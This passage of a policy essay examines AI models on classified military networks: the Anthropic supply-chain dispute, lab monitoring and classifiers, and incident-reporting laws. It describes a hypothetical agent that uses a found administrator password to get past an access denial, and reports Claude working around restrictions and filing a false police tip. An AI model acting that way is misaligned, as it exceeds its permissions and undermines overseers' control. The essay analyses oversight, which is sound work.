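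The majority's reasoning is weakest where it treats an open refusal as "manipulation". In section 4713, that word ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so it is naturally read as something similarly underhand. If it covered any restriction that a maker deliberately builds in, a photocopier that blocks copying of banknotes would be a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. But Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) also cites a dictionary, the *Oxford English Dictionary*, on "sabotage", "malice" and "manipulation", along with a Senate report on the law.

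On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote.

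### Can a military depend on a supplier's consent?

Supporters of the designation emphasise a commander's needs. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that takes the work, becomes essential to it and then "reserves control over lawful military uses". Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, similarly reads the D.C. Circuit's ruling as confirming that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

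This is a good argument for not buying Claude. Suppose a headquarters uses Claude to sort reports of incoming drones, and Claude declines some of them because they look like requests to choose targets. The officers may lose time they need to respond, whether or not Anthropic meant any harm. They could not easily learn in advance which requests the model would refuse. A supplier that openly opposes some lawful missions also gives the Pentagon a reason to wonder how it will train its next model.

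Critics reply that the Pentagon could have acted on all of this without calling Anthropic a threat, by ending the contract and buying from OpenAI. Anthropic opens its brief by explaining that it is not asking the court to make the Pentagon buy from it. Lawfare argues that the "espionage verbs" in section 3252 describe hostile acts done in secret. Anthropic acted openly when it wrote its objections into a contract and then repeated them to *The New York Times*.

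The government's best response is that cancelling Anthropic's own agreement would not have removed Claude from products that Palantir and others sell to the Pentagon. That is a real gap, but Michael did not give it as a reason in his memo. Lin noted that ordinary rules already bar contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to companies the government has debarred. The Pentagon could also have told its contractors to stop using Claude on particular projects.

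The government's choice of legal tool matters because other suppliers are watching. Just Security describes section 3252 as a narrow power for protecting the military's most sensitive systems, and warns against using it to settle a dispute over contract terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, objects that the ruling has broadened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less certain of their position. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google and another from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the government. The briefs show that the concern extends well beyond Anthropic and its investors, though their number doesn't settle what the law means.

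### The lab's dilemma

Anthropic won in California largely by showing that it lacked the access needed to sabotage its model. Without that access, it also could not enforce its two red lines.

A lab that wants to enforce limits must keep some control over the running model, as OpenAI says it does with its filters. Such a filter could block a lawful request during an operation, which is much closer to an "operational veto" than anything Anthropic had. Yet the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI the same week it called Anthropic a threat. The obvious difference is that OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon would evidently tolerate a lab's power over its model as long as it trusted the lab to use that power as the Pentagon wished.

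Trust of this kind gives a lab little protection. If OpenAI's filters blocked something the Pentagon badly wanted, an official could make the argument in Michael's memo against OpenAI, with a stronger technical case than Michael had against Anthropic. Giving up control would not protect OpenAI either, because the D.C. Circuit majority counted the restrictions that a lab trains into its model as part of the risk, and every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests. The majority held only that the Pentagon had enough evidence to treat Anthropic's model as a security risk, not that every such model is one. But that leaves the Pentagon largely free to choose which lab to exclude.

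A contract could reduce the problem by listing what the model will refuse, letting the Pentagon test those refusals and naming the person who may override them. The Pentagon would face fewer surprises, and the lab could show that it had hidden nothing. The two sides would still have to agree on who can override a refusal. By Michael's account, Anthropic proposed in December that someone at Anthropic should decide, while the Pentagon would presumably insist on one of its own officers.

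## Who can see how the model is used?

A lab can't enforce a limit on its model, or learn that the model keeps making the same mistake, unless somebody sees what people ask it and what it answers. Labs closely monitor how ordinary customers use their models, but on a classified network the government decides whether the lab sees any of this.

### How a lab watches ordinary customers

Anthropic had to do without its usual commercial monitoring on classified networks. That monitoring starts with classifiers, which sort text into permitted and forbidden. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* lists such detection models among its safety features. A classifier can check a prompt before the main model answers, or the answer before the customer receives it, and software can then block the exchange or save it for someone to read. According to Anthropic, a Safeguards team that includes engineers,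 policy staff and threat-intelligence specialists enforces the rules in real time and looks for new kinds of misuse.

A classifier finds only the kinds of harm its makers thought of. When Claude gained the ability to operate a computer, Anthropic used classifiers to detect predictable abuses, such as creating social media accounts. To find abuses it hadn't predicted, it used "hierarchical summarization", in which a model summarizes a large amount of activity in stages until a person can spot patterns. Human reviewers then looked at users who seemed to be doing harm and acted against those they confirmed had committed violations.

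Reading conversations together also helps identify false alarms. Anthropic found that its classifier for nuclear-weapons misuse performed well in real use but wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East. When the company's software summarised several of the flagged conversations together, it correctly identified them as news discussions.

Customers can also report misuse, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports as a second main way to find it, alongside automatic detection. Anthropic punishes violations with warnings, suspensions and bans. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it banned 1.45 million accounts and reversed 1,700 bans on appeal. These totals don't measure dangerous misuse, because Anthropic also bans accounts for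 breaking more mundane rules, such as its limits on which countries it serves.

Labs also learn from monitoring how misuse is changing. In June 2026, Anthropic published a study of 832 accounts it had banned over the previous year in connection with cyber threats. It rated 33% of the actors as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the next six. A lab that can't monitor how its model is used on a classified network would miss a similar shift among users there.

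### Claude Gov's risk scores

Anthropic could not do any of this for Claude Gov, because it could not read the prompts or the risk scores that a monitoring tool gave them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not identify anyone in the government or at a contractor who read the scores, so the tool may have recorded scores that nobody used.

The court also mentions scores only for prompts, not answers. Suppose an analyst asked a harmless question about a port and Claude invented a shipping record in reply. The prompt would get a low score, and a reviewer who checked only high scores would miss the mistake.

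Some of Anthropic's evidence is weaker because the company can't see prompts or refusals. It told the court that, apart from the negotiations over its restrictions, it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the restrictions had obstructed a military operation. Both statements may well be true, but Anthropic learns only about the problems its customers choose to mention.

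The Pentagon has a good reason to withhold its prompts from a supplier. A month of questions from one headquarters could show which towns its officers are studying and what they fear, which would be valuable to a foreign spy at the lab. So the secrecy around Claude Gov is not in itself a sign that anyone was hiding misuse.

### What OpenAI and Google can see

OpenAI claims much more. It says its cloud deployment "will enable us to independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, with help from its classifiers and the cleared staff it keeps "in the loop". It also says it stayed out of classified deployments earlier because its safeguards weren't ready.

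OpenAI's February 2026 claim was about the future. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the company would enforce its red lines partly through technical systems it still planned to build. ChatGPT has since gone into use in Maven, but OpenAI has not published what its classifiers or staff can see there.

Even a reviewer who could read every prompt might not be able to verify how the model was being used. An analyst could ask ChatGPT to match two lists of phone numbers, and the request would look the same whether the numbers belonged to foreign smugglers or to Americans. A request to rank ten possible targets might not show whether an officer would check the ranking or a weapon would act on it. The reviewer would also have to know where the data came from and what happened to the answer.

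Some information may flow back to OpenAI, judging by a section heading in the February amendment to its contract. The section is called "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", according to The Intercept, but the government redacted all of its text. Refining a model is hard without learning where it fails, but OpenAI could learn that from test questions written for the purpose, without seeing anything an analyst had typed.

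Google seems to have less visibility into how its model is used than OpenAI claims to have. Google cannot see the queries or the answers on classified networks, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. While Google was negotiating its classified deal, more than 580 employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all such work, warning that harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", the same article reports. Google signed the deal anyway, and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that the company agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

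Google probably cannot see how its model is used from its ordinary offices, since an isolated network sends nothing to them. But a cleared Google employee could see some of that use from a terminal inside the network if the contract allowed it. OpenAI says its own employees will work this way.

### What a cleared employee may see, tell and stop

A security clearance makes a person eligible to see secrets, but they also need a work-related reason to see each one, known as "need to know". An OpenAI engineer who installs ChatGPT at one command might be allowed to read its error messages but not its users' prompts, and might see nothing from another command. OpenAI has not said how much its staff may read. Under the amendment that The Intercept obtained, OpenAI's embedded engineers provide support. Support engineers hear about the problems that users report, and users are unlikely to report their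 own rule-breaking.

If a cleared OpenAI researcher discovered that an office was building profiles of thousands of Americans, she could not simply email her boss in San Francisco. People with access to classified information sign a lifelong non-disclosure agreement, and telling someone who isn't authorised to know can be a crime. She could tell a cleared colleague on the same contract or a government inspector general. She could perhaps also tell the company's most senior responsible manager, who must normally be cleared for the company to hold a facility clearance, but the Pentagon could decide that this manager had no need to know. OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract, and it might have to make that decision without telling its board why.

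It is also unclear which uses OpenAI's researchers could stop. In discussions of weapons, a human "in the loop" is usually someone who must approve an action before it happens. OpenAI's staff can't approve every prompt from a large military organisation, and the company describes the researchers' task as helping to "improve systems over time". None of its published contract terms lets an employee stop a particular use.

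Critics doubted the arrangement from the start. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) objected that OpenAI had not explained how a few experts could oversee an organisation with more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilians. It also cited a CNBC report that Altman had told his staff Hegseth would make the final decisions on how the Pentagon used the technology. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said only publishing the contract could resolve the confusion. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told the outlet he no longer trusted OpenAI's account, though he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

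A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI wondered whether even a one-star general could report an abuse of OpenAI's systems without Hegseth reassigning the general. A contractor's engineer, who needs the Pentagon's permission to be in the building, is in a weaker position.

These critics had not read the deal, so they could show that OpenAI had left a lot unexplained but not that its monitoring would fail. If OpenAI's cleared researchers are allowed to read the prompts that the classifiers flag, the company will see far more than Anthropic could.

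### Who in the government reads the logs?

The government can, in principle, see everything that happens on its own networks. Its standard security controls require systems to log what users do and somebody to review the logs. In 2011, after an Army analyst gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks, President Obama ordered agencies to set up programmes against insider threats. These programmes monitor what people do on classified networks and can capture keystrokes and screenshots.

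Such checks do catch people. In 2013 the National Security Agency's inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. One man had looked up a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and an audit found the searches four days later.

But that man was acting for himself. Insider-threat staff look for employees who steal secrets or abuse their access, and an analyst who profiles Americans because a commander asked for it looks like an employee doing the job. The commander is a poor choice to review that analyst's prompts, and a lawyer or intelligence-oversight officer from outside the unit would be better.

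Detecting misbehaviour by the model requires yet another kind of reviewer. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed The Intercept to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing. If an AI agent did something similar inside an enclave while working under an analyst's account, the log might make it look as if the analyst had done it. Reviewers would need records that separate the agent's actions from the user's, and enough knowledge of AI to recognise when the agent is acting strangely. The Pentagon's 2025 guide on AI security calls for monitoring of models in use, but it doesn't specify who should read the models' output.

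### An invented example

Even a conscientious agency would have trouble finding prohibited prompts in its logs, because they are rare. In a hypothetical example, users of a classified model send two million prompts a day, and one in 100,000, or 20 a day, is prohibited. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless prompts would flag 18 prohibited prompts and about 2,000 harmless ones each day.

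The classifier then catches 18 of the 20. It also flags about 2,000 of the 1,999,980 harmless prompts, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If each alert takes five minutes to review, the day's alerts take about 168 hours, or a full shift for 21 people. The reviewers must all have clearances, and because alerts also arrive on weekends, the agency would have to employ about 30 reviewers to have 21 at work every day.

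Two million prompts a day is a plausible number. The unclassified GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026), so it would reach two million if each user asked little more than one question a day. Some managers are pushing staff to use AI more. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring work into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once.

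The workload depends almost entirely on the false alarms, as the table shows for the same two million prompts.

| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Alerts a day | Hours of review | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 20,000 | 1,668 | 209 |
| 0.1% | About 2,000 | 168 | 21 |
| 0.01% | About 220 | 18 | 2 or 3 |

The middle row may be optimistic for a military network. A classifier that mistook talk about the news for nuclear misuse would probably raise many false alarms at a headquarters where people routinely write about missiles. An agency could retrain the classifier on its own harmless prompts, but someone would first have to read and label them.

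The agency could also have a second AI model group related alerts, as Anthropic does with its commercial customers. If that turned the day's 2,018 alerts into 300 cases that took ten minutes each, six or seven reviewers could handle them. But both models might miss the same problems, particularly if they come from the same lab.

### If the lab may not read the flagged text

Suppose the agency runs the classifier and tells the lab only how many alerts it produced. The lab learns that there were 2,018 yesterday, but it cannot pick out the 18 that matter.

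The lab would not notice if misuse doubled. With 40 prohibited prompts a day, the classifier would catch 36, and the daily total of flagged prompts would rise from 2,018 to 2,036. If false alarms occur independently of each other, chance will typically put the daily total about 45 above or below its average, so an increase of 18 is too small to stand out. The lab could detect it by averaging over several weeks, provided that nothing else changed. In practice, a crisis abroad would lead thousands of analysts to ask about the same frightening subject, and the false alarms would jump.

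Alert counts become much more useful when the agency breaks them down by office. If all 20 prohibited prompts came from one office that sends 2,000 prompts a day, that office would produce 20 alerts instead of its usual two or so false alarms. Without reading any prompts, the lab could ask the agency to investigate. But the government may object to sharing even these numbers, because a burst of activity at a particular command can reveal that an operation is coming.

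### Checking without reading everything

A cleared third party, such as a government-funded research centre or an auditor that both sides accept, could read the flagged prompts and tell the lab only whether anyone had broken its rules. The lab would get an answer it could act on, and the Pentagon would not have to show military secrets to a company that also sells to the public. But the government grants the third party's clearance and can take it away. The government might also classify the answer itself, since officials tend to classify findings such as "someone used the model for mass surveillance". The lab's contract would have to guarantee in advance that it may receive the answer in an unclassified form.

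Alternatively, the lab could write the classifier and the agency could run it. The lab knows its own rules and how its model tends to behave, and the agency would keep the prompts. Claude Gov's scoring tool was close to this arrangement and shows its main weakness, which is that the lab can't tell whether anyone acts on the alerts. The lab also never sees the false alarms, so it can't correct them. An agency that gets 2,000 false alarms a day will be tempted to raise the threshold until the alerts stop, which may also remove most of the 18 real ones.

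Some chips can produce a signed record of which program ran on them, so a lab could confirm that the agency was running the lab's classifier unaltered. Researchers studying how rival countries might verify an AI treaty have proposed similar methods, including monitoring devices attached to AI chips, because those countries would also want to prove compliance without revealing their data. Somebody would need permission to carry the record out of the enclave, however, and it would not cover an analyst's use of another company's model.

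Officials and labs are discussing safeguards, mostly in private. In March, OpenAI said that the Pentagon planned a working group with the labs and cloud providers, and that it expected the group to discuss privacy and national security. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were attacking its approach to AI as "ad-hoc". Neither effort has produced a public plan for checking how people use a model on a classified network.

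A simple test would work with any of these arrangements. Each month, a cleared tester could mix 50 forbidden prompts, written for the test and containing no secrets, with the real ones, without telling the agency's reviewers which they were. If the reviewers found 45, the lab could be fairly confident that the monitoring worked. If they found five, the lab would know there was a problem with the classifier or the people reading its alerts, and could tell the Pentagon without seeing any real prompts.

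## Who must be told when something goes wrong?

A reviewer who finds a real problem in a classified network's logs has to decide whom to tell based on the kind of problem. In a security breach, somebody gets into a system or takes data without permission. In a malfunction, the model gives a badly wrong answer or does something nobody authorised. In a prohibited use, the model does what the customer asks, but the request breaks the contract or the lab's usage policy.

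American contractors have reported breaches to the Pentagon under fixed rules for more than a decade. Those rules cover malfunctions only when they also look like breaches. The government has internal channels for reporting illegal uses, but no general rule requires it to tell the lab that built the model about them.

### Rules written for breaches

The main reporting rule is DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause in the Pentagon's supplement to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Companies with a facility clearance must also follow part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which governs how private firms protect classified information. Cloud companies have further duties.

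| Rule | Trigger | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | A cyber incident affecting a contractor's unclassified system that holds defence information, or support the Pentagon has designated as operationally critical | Contractor tells the Pentagon | 72 hours from discovery |
| 32 CFR part 117 | Loss or suspected compromise of classified information | Cleared contractor tells its government security agency | Promptly, after a preliminary inquiry |
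| 32 CFR part 117 | A cyber incident on a defence contractor's approved classified system | Contractor tells the Pentagon | Immediately |
| 32 CFR part 117 | Possible espionage or sabotage | Contractor tells the FBI | Promptly |
| DFARS 252.239-7010 | A cyber incident related to a cloud service | Cloud contractor tells the Pentagon | None stated |
| FedRAMP | A security incident at a certified, unclassified service | Provider tells FedRAMP and affected agencies | As little as 15 minutes |

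The 72-hour clause would apply if thieves took controlled Pentagon documents from a lab's office network, but not if they took documents from the Pentagon's own secret network. The clause is also written for procurement contracts, while the 2025 deals with the labs were other transaction agreements. Another regulation, part 236 of title 32, mostly closes the gap for such agreements by requiring similar reporting under every kind of Pentagon agreement in which a contractor's systems hold defence information.

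The theft of a lab's model weights might not trigger the clause, which protects controlled information that the Pentagon supplies or that a contractor produces for Pentagon work. A lab that trains a model for the general public and then sells it to the military could argue that the weights fall into neither category.

The clause defines a cyber incident as "actions taken through the use of computer networks" that compromise a system or might harm it. This definition doesn't require a human attacker, so an AI agent that logged in with somebody else's password could cause a reportable incident. Misreading a satellite photograph probably wouldn't count, because the model would have had permission to view the photograph and would have compromised nothing.

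The follow-up duties suggest the drafters were thinking of hackers. The contractor must send the Pentagon any malicious software it finds and keep images of the affected computers for at least 90 days. The clause does not explicitly require what the Pentagon would need to investigate a wrong answer: the prompt, the answer, the integrator's standing instructions and the exact version of the model.

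### When the customer breaks the rules

The Pentagon's Directive 5148.13 requires staff to report "questionable intelligence activities", such as unlawful spying on Americans, to intelligence-oversight officials, and to report the most serious matters immediately. Its law-of-war directive requires staff to report possible violations up the chain of command, and requires contractors to report them too.

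These channels handle conduct that may violate the law or the government's own policies, but a lab's terms can forbid conduct that both allow. For example, an analyst who used Claude Gov to profile thousands of Americans from purchased data might break Anthropic's terms without committing a reportable offence. Even if the conduct were illegal, the report would go to government lawyers and commanders, not to the lab.

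A contract could require the Pentagon to tell the lab about violations. The terms OpenAI has published contain no such requirement, although the redacted oversight section might. To protect its operations, the Pentagon could tell the lab only that somebody had used the model for prohibited surveillance and that the use had stopped. That would be enough for the lab to decide whether to ask for stronger filters or enforce its contract.

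### What the AI laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer to covering malfunctions. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

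The law covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, if any of these leads to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

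SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. A lawful airstrike that killed 60 people because a model had misidentified a building would be hard to report as a catastrophic risk. The loss-of-control category has no such exclusion, so a death caused by a model that ignored its operators might still count. But SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and secrecy law would stop a lab from sending classified details to a state emergency office.

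The part about deception fits an enclave badly because it concerns a model that subverts its *developer's* controls or monitoring. The Pentagon and the cloud hosts ran whatever controls existed for Claude Gov, so a model that tricked them might not have met the definition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

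The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. But the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. So a lab that supplied a model only to American intelligence agencies would not have to report incidents involving that model to a European regulator.

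A lab that cannot see an incident has no practical duty to report it under any of these laws, because the deadlines run from when the lab discovers the incident, determines that it happened or becomes aware of it. It would be unfair to punish a lab for not reporting something it could not know about. But these rules also give labs an incentive to agree to see less of their customers' use, since they then have fewer incidents to report. The laws could reduce that incentive by requiring labs to ask their government customers regularly about serious incidents and to record the answer or the refusal to give one.

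### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

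These companies would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that it is material. They would also have to give the Pentagon a standing file on their security measures, the people with access to their weights and training, and past cases of a model evading safeguards or acting without prompting. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

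The sponsors emphasise different dangers. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks spoke of adversaries trying to steal American technology, and the summary of a Fox television interview, *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, mentions his concern about Chinese nationals working at the labs. The bill's title reflects Banks's concern, but the seven-day rule would also cover a model that misbehaved when no spy was involved.

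The reporting deadlines match those in a broader bill that Senator Gillibrand introduced alone in June, as summarised by her office. That bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), defines an AI incident broadly. The definition covers a model that tries to copy its own weights out of a system, and any unauthorised change to training data, safety filters or an integrator's standing instructions. It also covers "materially concerning model behavior" that the lab has not already disclosed, including deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action. It does not list a customer's breach of the lab's usage policy.

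PolicyRisk reports that the June bill would require contractors' reports to describe the affected systems, whether anyone had accessed or altered the weights, and what the company had done to contain the problem. The Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. Defense One (2026) reported that the bill would also require the Pentagon to identify the accountable human decision-maker when it uses AI in high-consequence operations.

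The October bill's $100 million threshold weakens it as a way of learning about failures in enclaves, because it could leave out some of the labs that matter most. OpenAI's 2025 deal had only $2 million committed by March 2026, so it would fall far short if the final rules counted money committed rather than a deal's ceiling. A lab that supplied its model through Palantir might have no qualifying deal of its own. Palantir might qualify, but it might know little about how the lab had trained the model.

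The certificate would also have limited value for copies already delivered. A lab can list the employees with access to the weights on its own servers. It may not know which of a cloud host's administrators can reach a copy on a secret network, so it could not honestly certify a complete list. The Pentagon's rules would have to require the host to supply that part of the file.

A lab would also have some control over when the seven days began. If it took a month to decide whether an odd behaviour was "material", it would arguably then have a week to report it. The Pentagon could fix this in its regulations by requiring a short preliminary notice while the lab investigated.

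### What are the bill's chances?

The October bill was still a proposal when Vincent described it on 8 October. Its most likely route into law is the annual defence policy act, and Fox says Banks worked on insider-threat reporting for that act. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House had passed its version of the act by mid-October, but only the Armed Services Committee had passed the Senate's. The Senate had withdrawn a motion to take up its version on 23 July, according to BillTrack50. Ioanes (2026) reported in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* that senators were still fighting over unrelated provisions on 12 November. Even if Congress enacted the reporting duty by the end of December, the Pentagon would have until about the end of June 2027 to write the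 rules.

Representative Ronny Jackson proposed another approach in the House in June. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would have the Pentagon publish guidance for AI contractors on insider threats. It states that no company would have to follow the guidance, and it contains no duty to report incidents.

Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a subcommittee draft from May, is more ambitious. It would create a Pentagon programme to collect and analyse reports of AI incidents and make sure somebody fixes the problems. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that no federal programme monitors AI incidents comprehensively. The draft defines incidents to include any event in which an AI system "operates outside approved guardrails", performs materially worse or could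 foreseeably cause unintended harm. That definition would cover the satellite photograph that the breach rules miss.

Under the House draft, soldiers, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any level could report incidents through a protected process with safeguards for classified information. The draft suits enclaves better than the Senate bills do, because the analyst using the model there is much more likely than the lab to notice a failure. But the draft left it unclear who would be required to report.

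It also offers contractors weak protection. Someone who reports in good faith would not face "adverse contract action" because of "that report alone". Wiley Rein warned that this might fall short of what contractors hope for. After Anthropic's supply-chain designation, a lab might fear that officials would combine its honest report of deceptive behaviour with some other complaint and exclude it. Wiley Rein also expected some contractors to become more reluctant to share unfinished models with the government.

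### Does the Pentagon have to tell the lab?

Under the October bill, as reported, information would go from the lab to the Pentagon, but not from the Pentagon to the lab. Gillibrand's June bill would add Congress as a recipient. Wiley Rein says the House programme would share lessons learned, which might include lessons for the labs, but does not describe any right for a lab to be told that its own model had failed. PYMNTS reported that other proposals in Congress, such as a draft from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would send developers' reports to the Commerce Department.

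The government has some practice in deciding when to warn a software maker. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a policy the White House published in 2017, agencies that discover an unknown software flaw weigh whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for spying. The policy favours disclosure in most cases but leaves the choice to the government. It may not cover a sentence that tricks a language model, since the code itself has no flaw. According to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2026 also set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" involving AI companies. This could become another channel for warnings.

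The Pentagon has a serious reason for keeping some failures to itself. If it told a lab that a model on a classified network could not recognise a certain kind of decoy, a spy at the lab could pass this on, and an enemy could build more of those decoys. The lab might also need months to train a replacement, and the enemy could exploit the weakness until then.

Keeping a failure secret from the lab can also do harm. The lab can't fix a fault it doesn't know about, and it may sell a closely related model to hospitals and banks, which could suffer the same failure. Many failures could be described without revealing secrets. For example, "The model used a password it had found in a document" reveals nothing about the military unit or its mission. A reasonable rule would require the Pentagon to send the lab an unclassified description within, say, 30 days, unless a named official decided in writing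 that even this would harm national security.

### A borrowed password

In a hypothetical case, a headquarters uses an AI agent on a secret network to prepare a weekly supply report. The lab handed over the model, a cloud company hosts it, and an integrator built the agent. The agent is allowed to read only one folder. One Monday it needs fuel figures from another folder but is denied access. It finds an administrator's password in an old set-up note, logs in as her and copies 400 files into its working area. Nobody complains about the report, because it is accurate.

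Nine days later, the administrator returns from leave and sees that her account was active while she was away. Security staff suspect a spy. After two more days they trace the activity to the agent.

| Rule | Does it apply? | Who would hear |
|---|---|---|
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | No, because the network is classified | Nobody |
| 32 CFR part 117 | Only if the affected system is a contractor's, or a contractor finds that secrets may have been compromised | The Pentagon or its security agency |
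| DFARS 252.239-7010 | Probably, if the host's contract contains the clause | The Pentagon |
| FedRAMP | No, because the network is classified | Nobody |
| SB 53 | No, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer | Nobody |
| RAISE Act | No, for the same reasons, and it is not yet in force | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | No, because the use is military | Nobody |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill (proposed) | Probably, once the lab knows | The Pentagon, within seven days |
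| House programme (proposed) | Yes, because the agent went outside its guardrails | A Pentagon official |

Under current rules, the Pentagon's security staff would learn what had happened, partly because the case looked like a break-in. They would probably change the password and delete the copied files. The lab and other commands that used the same agent would hear only if someone chose to tell them.

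The Banks–Gillibrand bill would do little once the agent had acted. If the Pentagon told the lab about the case on day 40, the lab would have until about day 47 to report it back to the Pentagon. The bill would have been much more useful before the incident. If the lab had seen its commercial agents borrow passwords two months earlier, it would have had to warn the Pentagon within a week of recognising that this was material, and the headquarters could have removed old passwords from its files.

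If the agent had stayed in its own folder and reported twice as much fuel as the base had, the security rules would probably not have required anyone to be told. A convoy might have run short of fuel, but no account or file would have looked suspicious. Of the rules in the table, only the House programme would clearly cover this case.

### Two months to report a false tip

Labs can be slow to find a malfunction even when they can read everything their model did. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that during the company's own evaluations and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access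 for all its internal evaluations.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the cases. The false tip hurt nobody, so it would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident under California law. If the Banks–Gillibrand bill had been law and Anthropic had still held a large enough Pentagon deal, these cases would probably have gone into the company's standing file, because working around a restriction is a way of evading a safeguard. Officials deciding what an agent on a secret network may do would have had good reason to want that information.

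But a seven-day deadline would not have helped much if most of the two months passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip. On a secret network the delay could be longer, because the lab has no transcripts to search and the people affected may have no way to contact it. A reporting deadline there needs to come with a duty to look for failures. Gillibrand's June bill would create that duty for high-consequence uses, such as support for lethal targeting. Before approving such a use, a senior official would have to ensure that the Pentagon had set up continuous monitoring of the system and logs good enough for an investigation.

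## Who answers when the model causes harm?

Reporting a model's failure to the Pentagon does not compensate the person it hurt, who can try to sue the government that used the model or the companies that supplied it. Congress and the courts have barred most kinds of lawsuits against the government over military operations. The companies have recently become easier to sue, but a victim may still be unable to prove what the model did, because the evidence is on a classified network.

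### Suing the government

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people seek damages for the negligence of federal employees. The Act has exceptions, and the Supreme Court added another in *Feres v. United States* (1950).

| Barrier | What it blocks | An example involving AI |
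|---|---|---|
| Discretionary function | Claims about decisions that call for policy judgement, even bad ones | Choosing one lab's model over another's |
| Combatant activities | Claims arising from combat in wartime | A strike on a wrongly identified building |
| Foreign country | Claims for injuries suffered abroad | An injury in Iran, even if the analyst made the mistake in Virginia |
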